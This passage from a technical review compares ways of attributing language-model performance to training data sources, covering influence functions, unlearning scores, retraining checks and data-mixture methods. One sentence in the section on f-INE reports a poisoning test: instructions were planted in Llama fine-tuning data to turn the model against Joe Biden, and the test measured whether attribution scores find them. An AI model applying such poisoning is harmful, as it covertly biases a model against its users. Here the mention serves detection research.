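Redundant examples lower a source's average score per example even within one step. Doubling A's examples in the first step from three to six less than doubles A's score, from 19.68 to 33.60. B's score falls from 9.84 to 8.40, although B has not changed. A's average and B's score fall by the same proportion because this model has only one parameter. In a language model, the extra examples would mainly reduce the scores of text that pushes the parameters in similar directions, so a large, uniform source would mostly lower its own average.

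Training sets can contain a lot of redundancy. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) fine-tuned a small pretrained model on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI. They scored each example by how much the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input varied during training. Removing the 45% of examples with the lowest scores reduced test accuracy only from 85.5% to 85.0%. But they chose those examples for their low scores, so removing a whole source of the same size could reduce accuracy more.

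Repeating a source makes it even more redundant. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with one specialised source at a time and kept the total number of training tokens fixed for each model size. In one comparison, they replaced fresh text from the source with repeats while holding its token share constant. Training four times on the same mathematics text was almost as good for held-out mathematics as training once on four times as much. With Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two repetitions. Two sources with equal token shares can therefore contribute different amounts because one has more repeated text, and how much repetition hurts depends on the source.

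How much repetition raises the loss also depends on the test set. Replacing fresh mathematics with repeats hardly changed the loss on held-out ArXiv papers or news. Repeated mathematics may be as useful as fresh mathematics for other kinds of text, but this test could not show a difference if mathematics contributes little to predicting news.

In other runs, Li and colleagues kept the amount of unique text from a source fixed, so each additional pass over it displaced web pages. As the number of passes grew, the loss on held-out text from that source first fell and then rose. It was lowest at about 5 to 6 passes for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Beyond that point, more repetition of the mathematics text made the model worse at mathematics, so the displaced web pages must have helped more with mathematics than the repetition did. These figures come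 from runs with a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decayed, as it does in most pretraining runs, the loss began to rise after fewer passes.

Studies disagree on how the best number of passes depends on the amount of unique text. Li and colleagues found almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.018. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a strong one in a mixture of one general source and two scarce ones. The best number was about 30 with a fifth of the base amount of scarce text, and below 7 with five times the base amount. The disagreement probably isn't due to the narrower range of amounts that Li and colleagues covered, which was fourfold, compared with 25-fold in the mixture study. If the best number follows a power law, the mixture results imply that it should still change by a factor of about 1.9 over a fourfold range. If heavy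 repetition works for small sources, a source that takes up little disk space can supply a large share of the training tokens before more passes stop helping.

Returns may also increase before they diminish. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by two of them, which found that models may learn a knowledge-dense source only once its share of the mixture passes a threshold. Below the threshold, such a source would contribute less than its token share, and a small increase in its share could have a large effect.

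### Small sources with large effects

A small source gets a larger share of the credit than its share of the tokens when it contains something that lowers the test loss and that the rest of the mixture mostly lacks. In the worked example, only B moves the parameter past 8. ArXiv's large share of the credit in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 run fits this pattern, but that result covers only one mathematics passage. No one seems to have compared credit with token share for all the training sources of a much larger model on a broad test set.

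The nearest evidence comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They applied influence functions to two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents, drawn in roughly the same proportions as the full mixture, by their influence on the models' answers to simple mathematics questions. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, supplied about ten times as many of the top-ranked documents as its share of the mixture would predict. Other code sources supplied about twice as many as their share would predict, at cutoffs ranging from the top 50 documents to the top 50,000. For factual questions, the most influential sources included Wikipedia and trivia.

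StackExchange's average influence may not have been ten times that of other sources. Ruis and colleagues found similar patterns at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that most reduced the probability of the models' answers, so negative influence may have cancelled much of StackExchange's positive influence. They also divided each document's score by the length of its gradient before counting sources, which removes some of the difference in how far each document moved the model. The counts suggest that code and StackExchange have unusually strong effects on mathematical answers in both directions, but they do not measure the net contribution of either.

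Anand and colleagues found a weaker hint that small groups matter more per example. In data for a Japanese voice assistant, smaller domains of requests tended to score higher. Health and fitness, for example, scored higher than home automation. Domains with more complex sets of requests also tended to score higher. Music and video scored differently despite having similar size and complexity. But these scores measure how much gradients changed during training, without reference to a test set. An example from a rare domain may score high only because the model is still learning that domain.

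### What mixture laws add

Data mixing laws avoid some of these problems because they use the results of many training runs instead of scores from one. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers train small and medium-sized models on various mixtures, then fit a formula that predicts the test loss on each source $i$:

$$L_i(h \mid N, D) \approx f_i(h \mid N, D)$$

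Here $h$ is the list of mixture weights, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. If tokens from every source reduced the loss equally, changing the weights at fixed $N$ and $D$ would not change the loss.

*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default proportions of SlimPajama, a public mixture of text sources, with proportions set by two methods for adjusting them. Both methods gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model lower perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, and better results on a test of general knowledge than the default proportions did.

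*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) uses a fitted law to predict the best mixture of four Pile sources for training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. The predicted best way to lower the loss on a single source was usually to train on that source alone. When the target was a mixture of sources, the predicted best training proportions always differed from the target's. So when the training proportions match the target's, an extra token from some sources must reduce the target loss more than one from others.

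At the best mixture, an extra token from any source in use changes the target loss by the same amount. If replacing a little Wikipedia with ArXiv would lower the loss, the mixture is not yet the best. Average scores over the run can still differ widely because they include tokens from early in training, when the model had more to learn from each source. A developer with a well-tuned mixture might therefore find that ArXiv scored three times as high per token as Wikipedia and still have no reason to add more ArXiv.

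## Checking the scores against retraining

Group influence and the trajectory formula both predict a removal effect, which researchers can measure directly by removing the data and retraining. They do this for many groups and usually report the correlation between the predicted and measured effects. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rankings. Fully retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so these tests use small models, small removals or short runs.

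### Coherent groups in linear models

Koh and colleagues ran the largest test, on the simplest models. They trained two-class or multiclass logistic regression on five datasets that included hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built about 1,700 groups, containing from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group in turn. They chose most groups so that the examples had something in common, because removing random groups would leave data much like the original and make the test easy. Some groups contained examples with similar features or gradients, for instance, and others contained only examples with strongly positive or strongly negative influence on one test example.

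For the constructed groups, the rank correlation between group influence and the real effect was between 0.89 and 0.99. For the natural groups in the other experiments, the correlation was 1 for the labelling rules and between 0.77 and 0.86 for the crowdworkers, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The constructed groups were probably easier to rank because their sizes varied so widely. A group with a quarter of the data will usually have a larger predicted effect and a larger real effect than a group a hundredth of its size.

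The predicted amounts were much less accurate than the rankings, and they were usually too small. Koh and colleagues explain this with the Newton step introduced earlier. The two methods predict different movements of the parameters:

$$\text{group influence: } H^{-1} g_s \qquad\qquad \text{Newton step: } (H - H_s)^{-1} g_s$$

Here $H_s$ is the Hessian of the removed group's own loss. Subtracting it makes the predicted movement larger, as in the worked example. The Newton step is exact for quadratic losses, and for other losses its error depends on third derivatives. On the four datasets where Koh and colleagues computed the Newton step, it came close to the retrained result, with the largest error on the hospital records. Most of the error in group influence therefore came from leaving out curvature that a second-order calculation can capture. However, the Newton step needs a new inverse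 Hessian for every group.

The size of the error is easiest to see when the group consists of identical copies of one example. Let $c$ be the share of the curvature that the copies supply in the direction they push. For the model's raw output on a test example, the Newton step gives

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{group influence}}{1 - c}$$

The worked example used the same factor, $1/(1 - c)$, to correct the movement. Since $c$ approaches 1 when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction, group influence underestimates a source most when nothing else in the mixture can replace it. It can therefore rank a replaceable source above an irreplaceable one whose removal would increase test loss more.

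Regularisation limits the problem because the usual penalty on large parameters adds curvature that remains whatever data is removed, so $c$ cannot reach 1. Koh and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally raised the correlation. But the penalties in their main experiments were weak, and their theory allowed far worse agreement than they observed. They leave open why the agreement was so close on real datasets, and whether it would also be close for neural networks.

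Group influence can also get the sign wrong for a group of varied examples, because the correction differs from one direction in parameter space to another. Suppose it predicts that removing a source will raise the test loss by 2 through one direction and lower it by 1 through another. The net prediction is a rise of 1, so the source looks helpful. But if the source supplies almost none of the curvature in the first direction and three quarters of it in the second, the rise stays at about 2 while the fall grows from 1 to 4, and removing the source would lower the loss by about 2.

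Koh and colleagues built an artificial dataset where this happens, with 120 training points from two overlapping clouds in 60 dimensions. They searched for the pairs of points whose predicted movement and Newton step differed most in direction, then solved for a test point on which the two estimates were almost unrelated. In another dataset, each group they removed consisted of copies of a single point, and they placed the points so that $c$ grew quickly for some and slowly for others. Groups with low influence could then have large effects. Both datasets were deliberately constructed to produce these results, so they don't show how often such cases occur.

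In the real datasets, group influence underestimated the effect of removing a group, except when it predicted that the removal would lower the loss on a test example. In those cases, the real fall was not consistently larger than the predicted one. This may be because, as in the worked example, the parameters move further than predicted, which would deepen the fall, but the test loss also curves upward, which makes the fall smaller or turns it into a rise. For a helpful group, both errors make the real effect larger than predicted. Estimates for harmful sources are therefore harder to correct, because the direction of the error is uncertain.

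### When the removed examples resemble each other

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested summed scores on groups where they should do badly. They formed each group from a random training example and the 399 examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Groups had only 100 examples for a small concrete-strength dataset. They made 50 groups for each of six dataset-model pairs, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to ResNet-9, a small image network. Then they retrained from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

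The rank correlation for group influence was strong on handwritten digits but close to zero in the harder cases. All the groups for a given dataset were the same size, so differences in size could not help with the ranking the way they probably did for Koh and colleagues. TracIn scores, summed over the examples in each group, did about as well as group influence.

Heo and colleagues add a term for the curvature of the test loss. Write $\delta_z$ for the movement $H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat w, z)$ that group influence predicts when example $z$ is removed, and $\delta_s$ for the sum of these movements over the group. Their estimate of the removal effect is

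$$\nabla L^{\top} \delta_s + \frac{1}{2}\, \delta_s^{\top} H_L\, \delta_s = \sum_{z \in s} \nabla L^{\top} \delta_z + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z \in s} \sum_{z' \in s} \delta_z^{\top} H_L\, \delta_{z'}$$

where $H_L$ is the Hessian of the test loss. The first sum is ordinary group influence. The second contains a term for every pair of examples, including each example paired with itself. A pair's term is large and positive when both examples would move the model in the same direction and the test loss curves steeply upward there.

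Because of the curvature term, adding up separate scores understates the effect of removing a group of near-duplicates and overstates the benefit of adding such a group. Suppose removing one document raises the test loss by 1 according to group influence, and the curvature term adds 0.1. Removing two copies doubles the movement, so the first part doubles to 2 and the curvature term quadruples to 0.4. The estimate is then 2.4, while the two separate estimates sum to 2.2. If we add documents instead, the first part changes sign and the curvature term does not. Adding one copy lowers the loss by 0.9, but adding two lowers it by only 1.6, less than the 1.8 we would get by summing the separate estimates.

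The new term raised the rank correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Noise from retraining may have caused some of the original disagreement, but noise alone can't explain such a consistent improvement. An older correction, which refines the estimate of how the parameters move instead of how the test loss responds, gave unstable results on the same models.

The formula still contains the other error that Koh and colleagues identified, because $\delta_s$ uses a Hessian that includes the removed group. At the resting point of the worked example, the formula raises the estimate for removing B from 0.75 to 1.03, compared with a true effect of 1.50. For A, it raises the estimate from −0.75 to −0.47, which still has the wrong sign. The same gap matters for two nearly identical web crawls, since only the curvature of the training loss reflects how one crawl keeps the parameters near their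 current values when the other is removed.

The extra term would take little computation for whole sources because it requires only the total movement for each source, not every pair of documents. Heo and colleagues did not try it. With 22 sources, 22 movement vectors would give each source's own curvature term and the terms for all 231 pairs. A large positive pair term would suggest that two sources change the test loss in overlapping ways.

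The team also used the formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. From about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses, each method picked 5% for each of seven tests, which covered mathematics, common sense, science and reading. Their method chose examples one at a time and lowered the score of any candidate that resembled those already chosen. They compared it with simply taking the examples with the highest individual influence:

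| Selection method | Average over seven tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest individual influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Random choice | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |

The influence-based methods in the table used the same gradients and the same starting model, so the difference between them comes from the interaction term. Choosing examples by individual influence did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tests, probably because the highest-scoring examples resemble one another. On handwritten digits, small sets chosen by individual influence contained only a few of the ten digits. For school mathematics, the highest score, 58.4, came from a simpler method that chose text whose internal representation in the model resembled that of the test questions.

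### Leaving out whole datasets

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* comes closer to measuring what a source contributes, because it removes whole datasets from a language model's training. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter version of OPT on eight datasets: three from the web or news, two of books, and one each of stories, Wikipedia articles and Hacker News posts. They then trained a new model without each dataset in turn.

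Every run had the same number of steps, so when one dataset was left out, the model trained more on the remaining seven. In a variant without this rule, runs that left out a large dataset were shorter, and large datasets looked more influential because removing them also reduced the amount of training. Equal steps suit a developer who has a fixed computing budget and wants to know which text to use.

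The paper introduces UnTrac, a way to estimate these effects. UnTrac starts from the finished model and reverses training on one dataset by taking steps that raise the loss on that dataset. The dataset's score is the resulting rise in test loss. With a single small step, the score would be roughly the gradient alignment at the last checkpoint, or group influence if the step used the inverse Hessian. UnTrac takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can capture changes that a linear estimate would miss.

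Unlearning takes a separate run for each training dataset. A variant called UnTrac-Inv instead unlearns the test set and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset, so one run covers them all. For small changes, the two methods give similar scores because the gradient alignment between two texts is the same in both directions.

The researchers compared the estimates with retraining on three test sets, made up of toxic language, sentences with gender bias and false answers to questions. A source with a positive score made the model better at predicting such text, which a developer would usually not want. The table gives Pearson correlations for eight datasets of equal size and for eight of different sizes:

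| Method | Toxic, equal | Biased, equal | False, equal | Toxic, different | Biased, different | False, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group influence | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Only the two unlearning methods had positive correlations in every column, although TracIn and group influence each did best in one. The unlearning methods' advantage is less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose the unlearning settings using the results on toxic language, which favours their own methods in those columns. The group influence scores also come from a rough version that estimated curvature from 256 training examples and normalised the training gradients, and EK-FAC might have done better.

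The larger problem is that each correlation rests on only eight datasets. A single correlation between eight pairs of numbers has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only two in the table do. The researchers split each test set into parts and averaged the correlations over the parts, which reduces noise from the choice of test examples but does not add datasets. They also repeated the scoring with different samples of training text, but this does not show how much the retrained models would vary with another random seed.

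The correlation depended heavily on the optimiser. On toxic language with datasets of equal size, unlearning with Adam gave the correlation of 0.42 in the table, while plain gradient steps gave −0.15. The researchers conclude that rescaling each parameter's update is important for unlearning.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of a dataset's task from that of its format. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on four tiny datasets and tested whether it could name the next number in digits. Two datasets taught this task, and two taught counting the letters in a word. In each pair, one dataset gave its answers in digits and the other in words. Retraining without each dataset showed that sharing the test's task mattered more than sharing its format. UnTrac and TracIn both ranked the two next-number datasets above the letter-counting ones. But TracIn scored the next-number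 dataset with answers in words far above the one with answers in digits, while retraining showed that the one with digits helped more.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, also retrained with one source left out at a time, but they used a simple text classifier and very little training data. In several domains, influence scores had a negative rank correlation with the measured usefulness of the sources. They calculated each source's score from at most five documents and suspect that the small training set made the curvature estimates unreliable. The result is weak evidence about influence in language models.

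### Replaying a run without one example

The trajectory formula predicts what would have happened in one particular run, so the cleanest test is to repeat that run. Deng and colleagues did this with the same initial parameters and the same batches, but left one example out of one update. They compared the change in the final test loss with two estimates. One assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), as Hara and colleagues' formula does, and the other models the AdamW optimiser that the team had actually used for training. These are some of the rank correlations:

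| Model | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
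| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When the team trained with SGD instead, the SGD version did better by a similarly wide margin, so the improvement in the table comes from matching the optimiser rather than from a generally better formula. Replays can expose this kind of error, but Nishida and colleagues' method for checkpoints, comparing two versions of a score, cannot reveal an assumption that both versions share.

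The mismatch could matter more for a source than for a single example. AdamW divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 10 at every step and half of it comes from one source. Under SGD, removing the source halves the parameter's movement. Under AdamW, the ratio is 10/10 with the source and 5/5 without it, so the parameter moves just as fast once the averages have settled. A score that assumes SGD would still attribute half of the movement to the source.

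The remaining error came mostly from the linear approximation and grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. For the handwritten digits, the AdamW scores ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested, but ranked examples from earlier steps less accurately.

This result is discouraging for pretraining. The batch sizes and amounts of data imply that the digit runs lasted 78 steps, the Llama runs 64 and the GPT-2 runs at most 96, compared with 143,000 for a Pythia model. The errors may not keep growing at the same rate over a longer run, since the effects of early examples may fade, which would remove some of the error. But high correlations over fewer than 100 steps are poor evidence that the method would work over a hundred thousand.

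Deng and colleagues also derived a formula for estimating the size of the error in each example's score. On the digit models, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true sizes. The formula requires no replays and adds only one product with the Hessian per step. The estimates can help someone decide which scores to distrust, but they do not correct the scores.

These experiments test single examples, not sources. For each of the two language models, the team removed 50 examples, one at a time. A source's score adds up the estimates for a huge number of examples, so random errors would largely cancel, and the total could be more accurate than the individual scores. Errors that its examples share would add up instead, and the optimiser mismatch could easily be one of them. Removing a source from every step also changes the training run much more than removing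 one example does, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

### How much the answer changes between runs

Two training runs with the same recipe can give the same example very different scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. One image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and a related method all selected noticeably different sets of influential examples when the data order changed.

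An average over runs can hide differences that matter. In one of their examples, removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 percentage point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is the same. A developer who can train only one model would rather remove the first data point, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would rather remove the second.

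Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one could tell, from the outcome of training, whether a group of data was included. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of wrongly concluding that the group was left out, and $\beta$ the chance of missing that it was. If the outcomes with and without the group follow two bell curves of the same width, the influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

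where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. At $\mu = 0$, nobody could do better than guessing. With equal error rates, a guess would be wrong 31% of the time at $\mu = 1$ and 7% at $\mu = 3$. They argue that one number is enough because training consists of many similar small steps, whose combined effect tends towards a bell curve.

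Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs. Their algorithm, f-INE, estimates it from one run. At many points in training, it compares the gradient alignment of batches that include the group with that of batches that do not. On Llama-3.1-8B, its scores for individual examples varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, the method for choosing fine-tuning data. The team had also planted instructions to turn the model against Joe Biden, and f-INE ranked more than 60% of them in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS.

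The stability is useful, but a stable score can still be wrong, and recovering planted examples doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing examples. The method also substitutes variation within one run for variation between runs, and the two may differ. The definition allows for groups, but the reported experiments score single examples.

Data order should matter less for a source than for a single image. Text from Pile-CC appears in nearly every batch, so the source cannot arrive early in one run and late in another. Noise in the retrained models is a bigger problem. If the final test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between one run with a source and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.007, so a removal effect of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging ten runs with the source and ten without would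 reduce the noise to about 0.002, but testing 22 sources this way would take 230 runs.

### Rankings and percentages

A correlation is easier to interpret as the chance of putting two sources in the right order. If scores and real effects roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the correlations above correspond to these rates:

| Test | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Group influence, linear models (lowest result) | 0.89 | 86% |
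| Trajectory formula modelling AdamW, GPT-2 at 0.0001 | 0.73 | 77% |
| UnTrac, toxic text, equal sizes | 0.42 | 64% |
| Trajectory formula assuming SGD, GPT-2 at 0.0001 | 0.37 | 63% |
| TracIn, false answers, different sizes | 0.08 | 53% |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. Eight datasets form 28 pairs, so a correlation of 0.42 means about 18 pairs are in the correct order instead of 14. Mistakes are most likely between sources with similar effects, so a wide gap between two scores is more reliable than their exact ranks. For language models, though, even a wide gap should be checked with a removal experiment.

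Reporting exact percentages requires much stronger evidence than ranking sources, because a method can rank sources well and still get their relative sizes badly wrong. For example, if two sources have the same group influence, but one supplies 10% of the curvature in the directions it affects and the other 80%, the Newton correction multiplies their effects by 1.1 and 5. A chart based on group influence would show them at 50% each, while their corrected shares would be 18% and 82%.

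Retraining cannot confirm the percentages from an accounting score, because it measures the effect of removing a source, not the source's share of the credit. After five steps of the worked example, A has 62% of the accounting credit but 73% of the two removal effects combined, even though both figures are exact.

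## Changing the data according to the scores

Developers usually want to know which changes to the data would improve the model, and they rarely need exact percentages. Researchers can test directly whether the scores identify such changes by adjusting the data according to the scores and training a model on the result.

### Removing text with negative scores

Wang and colleagues tried deleting the text that scored badly. They trained GPT-2 on a random 10 billion tokens of the Pile and computed In-Run Data Shapley scores with the Pile's validation set as the test set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. A new model trained without them reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations. First-order scores worked about as well.

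If the deleted texts had merely been useless, the new model would have needed about 16% fewer iterations, because every batch would have contained more useful text. The actual reduction was larger, which suggests that some of them were slowing the model's learning. Many of the deleted texts were low quality, though others may have scored badly only because they differed from the validation set.

The test provides less evidence about individual texts. Most texts probably appeared in only one training step, so each score depends on what the model had learned by then. A text that raised the test loss early on might have helped later, but the filter removes it from the whole run.

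Influence functions, computed from the finished model's last linear layers, also produced a useful filter, only slightly worse than In-Run Data Shapley's. The two methods measure different kinds of contribution, so faster training doesn't establish that either set of scores is correct. Filtering also worked despite the optimiser mismatch that Ding and colleagues measured, so scores far too inaccurate for dividing credit can evidently still be good enough for filtering.

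### TiKMiX

*TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) adjusts the proportions of whole domains during pretraining. A classifier sorts RefinedWeb, a public web dataset, into 26 domains. Between stages of training, the method measures each domain's group influence on a set of benchmarks and uses the results to choose the next mixture. The measurement takes little text, since using 0.5 billion tokens instead of 0.1 billion raised the final benchmark average only from 45.5 to 45.6.

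The paper's group score is the same group influence as before, which is algebraically identical to the sum of the individual examples' influences. Adding the gradients first only saves computation. The score therefore misses the interactions between examples, which is the flaw the paper criticizes in the sum and proposes the score to fix.

The scores form a matrix $M$ with a row for each benchmark and a column for each domain. If $h_j$ is the weight of domain $j$ in the mixture, the predicted benefit to benchmark $i$ is

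$$P_i = \sum_j M_{ij} h_j$$

Maximising the total benefit alone would put all the weight on a single domain, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. The simpler version of the method, TiKMiX-D, therefore minimises

$$\mathrm{std}(\hat P) - \sum_i \hat P_i + \sum_j h_j \log h_j$$

where $\hat P$ is $P$ after rescaling to make the benchmarks comparable. The standard deviation favours even gains across benchmarks, the sum of $\hat P_i$ favours large gains, and the last term favours a varied mixture. The new mixture must also have at least as large a predicted benefit as the old one on every benchmark. The resulting weights therefore partly reflect a built-in preference for variety, whatever the influence scores are.

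A second version, TiKMiX-M, is meant to capture interactions between domains. It computes the influence of many mixtures near a starting point, fits a regression model to the results and searches for the mixture with the highest predicted influence. However, it computes these influences with the same additive formula. If every mixture uses the same curvature estimate, a mixture's influence is the weighted average of its domains' influences plus sampling noise, so there are no interactions for the regression model to fit.

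The team did check additivity on 254 mixtures. The influence of a sample from each mixture correlated with the weighted sum at about 0.85 on the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks and 0.93 on TriviaQA. The team concludes that the outcome of mixing is highly predictable, but it did not train models on the mixtures for this check, so the check mainly compares the formula with itself on different samples of text.

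Another experiment did compare influence with trained models. The team trained a separate 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of each of ten mixtures. The correlation between a mixture's total influence and its average benchmark score was an encouraging 0.79, but with only ten mixtures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

The main comparison used 1-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The strongest baselines included RegMix, which trains hundreds of tiny models on different data mixtures and uses a regression to choose one fixed mixture.

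| | RegMix | TiKMiX-D | TiKMiX-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 66.2 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 33.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Average of the other seven benchmarks | 42.3 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Average of all nine | 43.9 | 45.5 | 45.9 |

More than half of TiKMiX-M's gain came on the two sets of ARC science questions. It also gained on benchmarks the method didn't target, beating RegMix by an average of about 1.5 points on the four that the team classed as out-of-domain. TiKMiX-D chose its mixture with about a fifth of the computation that RegMix used.

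It is less clear how much of the gain came from the influence scores. RegMix kept one mixture for the whole run, whereas TiKMiX changed it, either once after 500 billion tokens or every 200 billion (the paper gives both accounts). Judging from the setup, at least some baselines also used mixtures from their original papers, rescaled to the available domains, which could have put them at a disadvantage. The best evidence for the scores is that choosing the mixture by loss instead of influence gave an average of at most 44.3, against 45.5 for TiKMiX-D.

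The advantage was smaller at 7 billion parameters, where TiKMiX-D averaged 56.0 and RegMix 55.3. RegMix did better on HellaSwag, ARC Easy and TriviaQA. These runs were also shorter, at 700 billion tokens.

### Learning interactions from small probes

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, measure interactions by experiment. Their method, Group-MATES, takes the current model, trains it briefly on one text and then on another, and records how far the loss falls on 128 reference examples. After probing 80,000 pairs this way, they train a small model to predict the effect of a pair from the two texts. With its two adjustable constants at their starting values of 1, the prediction is

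$$I(x_1) + (1 - r)\, I(x_2)$$

where $I$ is the predicted influence of a text on its own and $r$ is the similarity of the two texts, from −1 to 1. A copy of the first text has a similarity of 1 and adds nothing. An unrelated text, with a similarity of 0, adds its full influence, and a text with a similarity of −1 adds twice its influence. In one pair, a text that solves an equation using the greatest common divisor and a text that defines the term were more useful together. The small model identifies overlap well but misses many of the strongest cases of texts helping each other.

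The probes measure real changes in loss, so they avoid the linear approximation used in gradient-based scores. But each probe measures only the immediate effect of two texts, and choosing a training set requires extending the predictions to billions of tokens. Group-MATES does this by adding texts one at a time within clusters of similar texts, where interactions are strongest.

Yu and colleagues tested Group-MATES on DCLM, a data-selection benchmark whose web text is already heavily filtered. Compared with random selection, it raised the average score on 22 tasks by 10.1% for a model with 412 million parameters and by 4.2% for one with 1.4 billion. Selecting the data took 12.2% and 6.7% of the total computation, respectively, which could have gone to more training under random selection.

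Without the interaction term, the smaller model lost about 36% of its gain over random selection. This is good evidence that interactions matter for choosing data, and the Llama selection test by Heo and colleagues also supports this. However, the value Group-MATES assigns to a text depends on which other texts it has already chosen, so the values for a source would not add up to a fixed total.

### Other ways to fill in the matrix

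TiKMiX uses group influence to fill in its matrix of effects, but there are other ways to estimate how training on one source changes the loss on another. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, use gradient alignment and point out its link to TracIn. They train a small proxy model with 82 million parameters and update the mixture weights as it learns:

$$h_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\, h_j \exp\Big( c\, \nabla \ell_j \cdot \sum_i \nabla \ell_i \Big)$$

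Here $\nabla \ell_j$ is the gradient on source $j$, $c$ controls the size of the update and $Z$ makes the weights sum to one. The sum over sources includes source $j$ itself, which adds the squared length of its own gradient. A source can therefore gain weight because training on it lowers the loss on other sources or because the model still has much to learn from it.

A larger model is then trained on a mixture set by the average weights over the proxy's run. On SlimPajama's seven sources, a 684-million-parameter model trained this way reached an average perplexity of 15.8, compared with 16.5 for equal weights. Its perplexity was lower on five sources and slightly higher on ArXiv and GitHub.

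Fan and colleagues tested effects between sources more directly by leaving the target source out of the training mixture. DoGE gave extra weight to StackExchange when the target was GitHub, and to French and Spanish when the target was Catalan. It beat equal weights on all seven SlimPajama targets. Because the model did not train on the target, the target's own gradient can't explain these gains. Gradient alignment therefore seems to identify useful relations between sources.

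DoGE's weights also changed over time, favouring ArXiv and StackExchange early, then moving towards web text and Wikipedia. This is nearly the reverse of the order Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-2, probably because DoGE's target was all seven sources and theirs was one mathematics passage. When Fan and colleagues trained larger models with separate weights for two, three or ten stages, none of these schedules clearly beat the fixed average, and the ten-stage one did much worse. A regular pattern in the scores over time is therefore weak evidence that training in that order would help.

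Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, examined several mixing methods and found that many of them assume a linear relation over a short stretch of training:

$$L_i^{\text{after}} = L_i^{\text{before}} - \sum_j M_{ij} h_j$$

The relation explained about 95% of the variation in loss between mixtures. The problem was that the methods often filled in the matrix inaccurately. Methods whose matrices were closer to a matrix fitted to trial runs tended to produce better models, though the correlation was moderate.

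Aioli estimates the matrix by training in short bursts, each mostly on one source, and alternating between sources. It records how each burst changes the loss on every source, then uses these changes to solve for the entries of $M$. In tests with 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama sources, Aioli beat equal weights every time, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points, while DoGE beat equal weights on only one combination. On the full set of seven sources, DoGE was worse than equal weights, contrary to Fan and colleagues' result. The two studies used different models and training setups, so DoGE's benefit may depend heavily on the setup.

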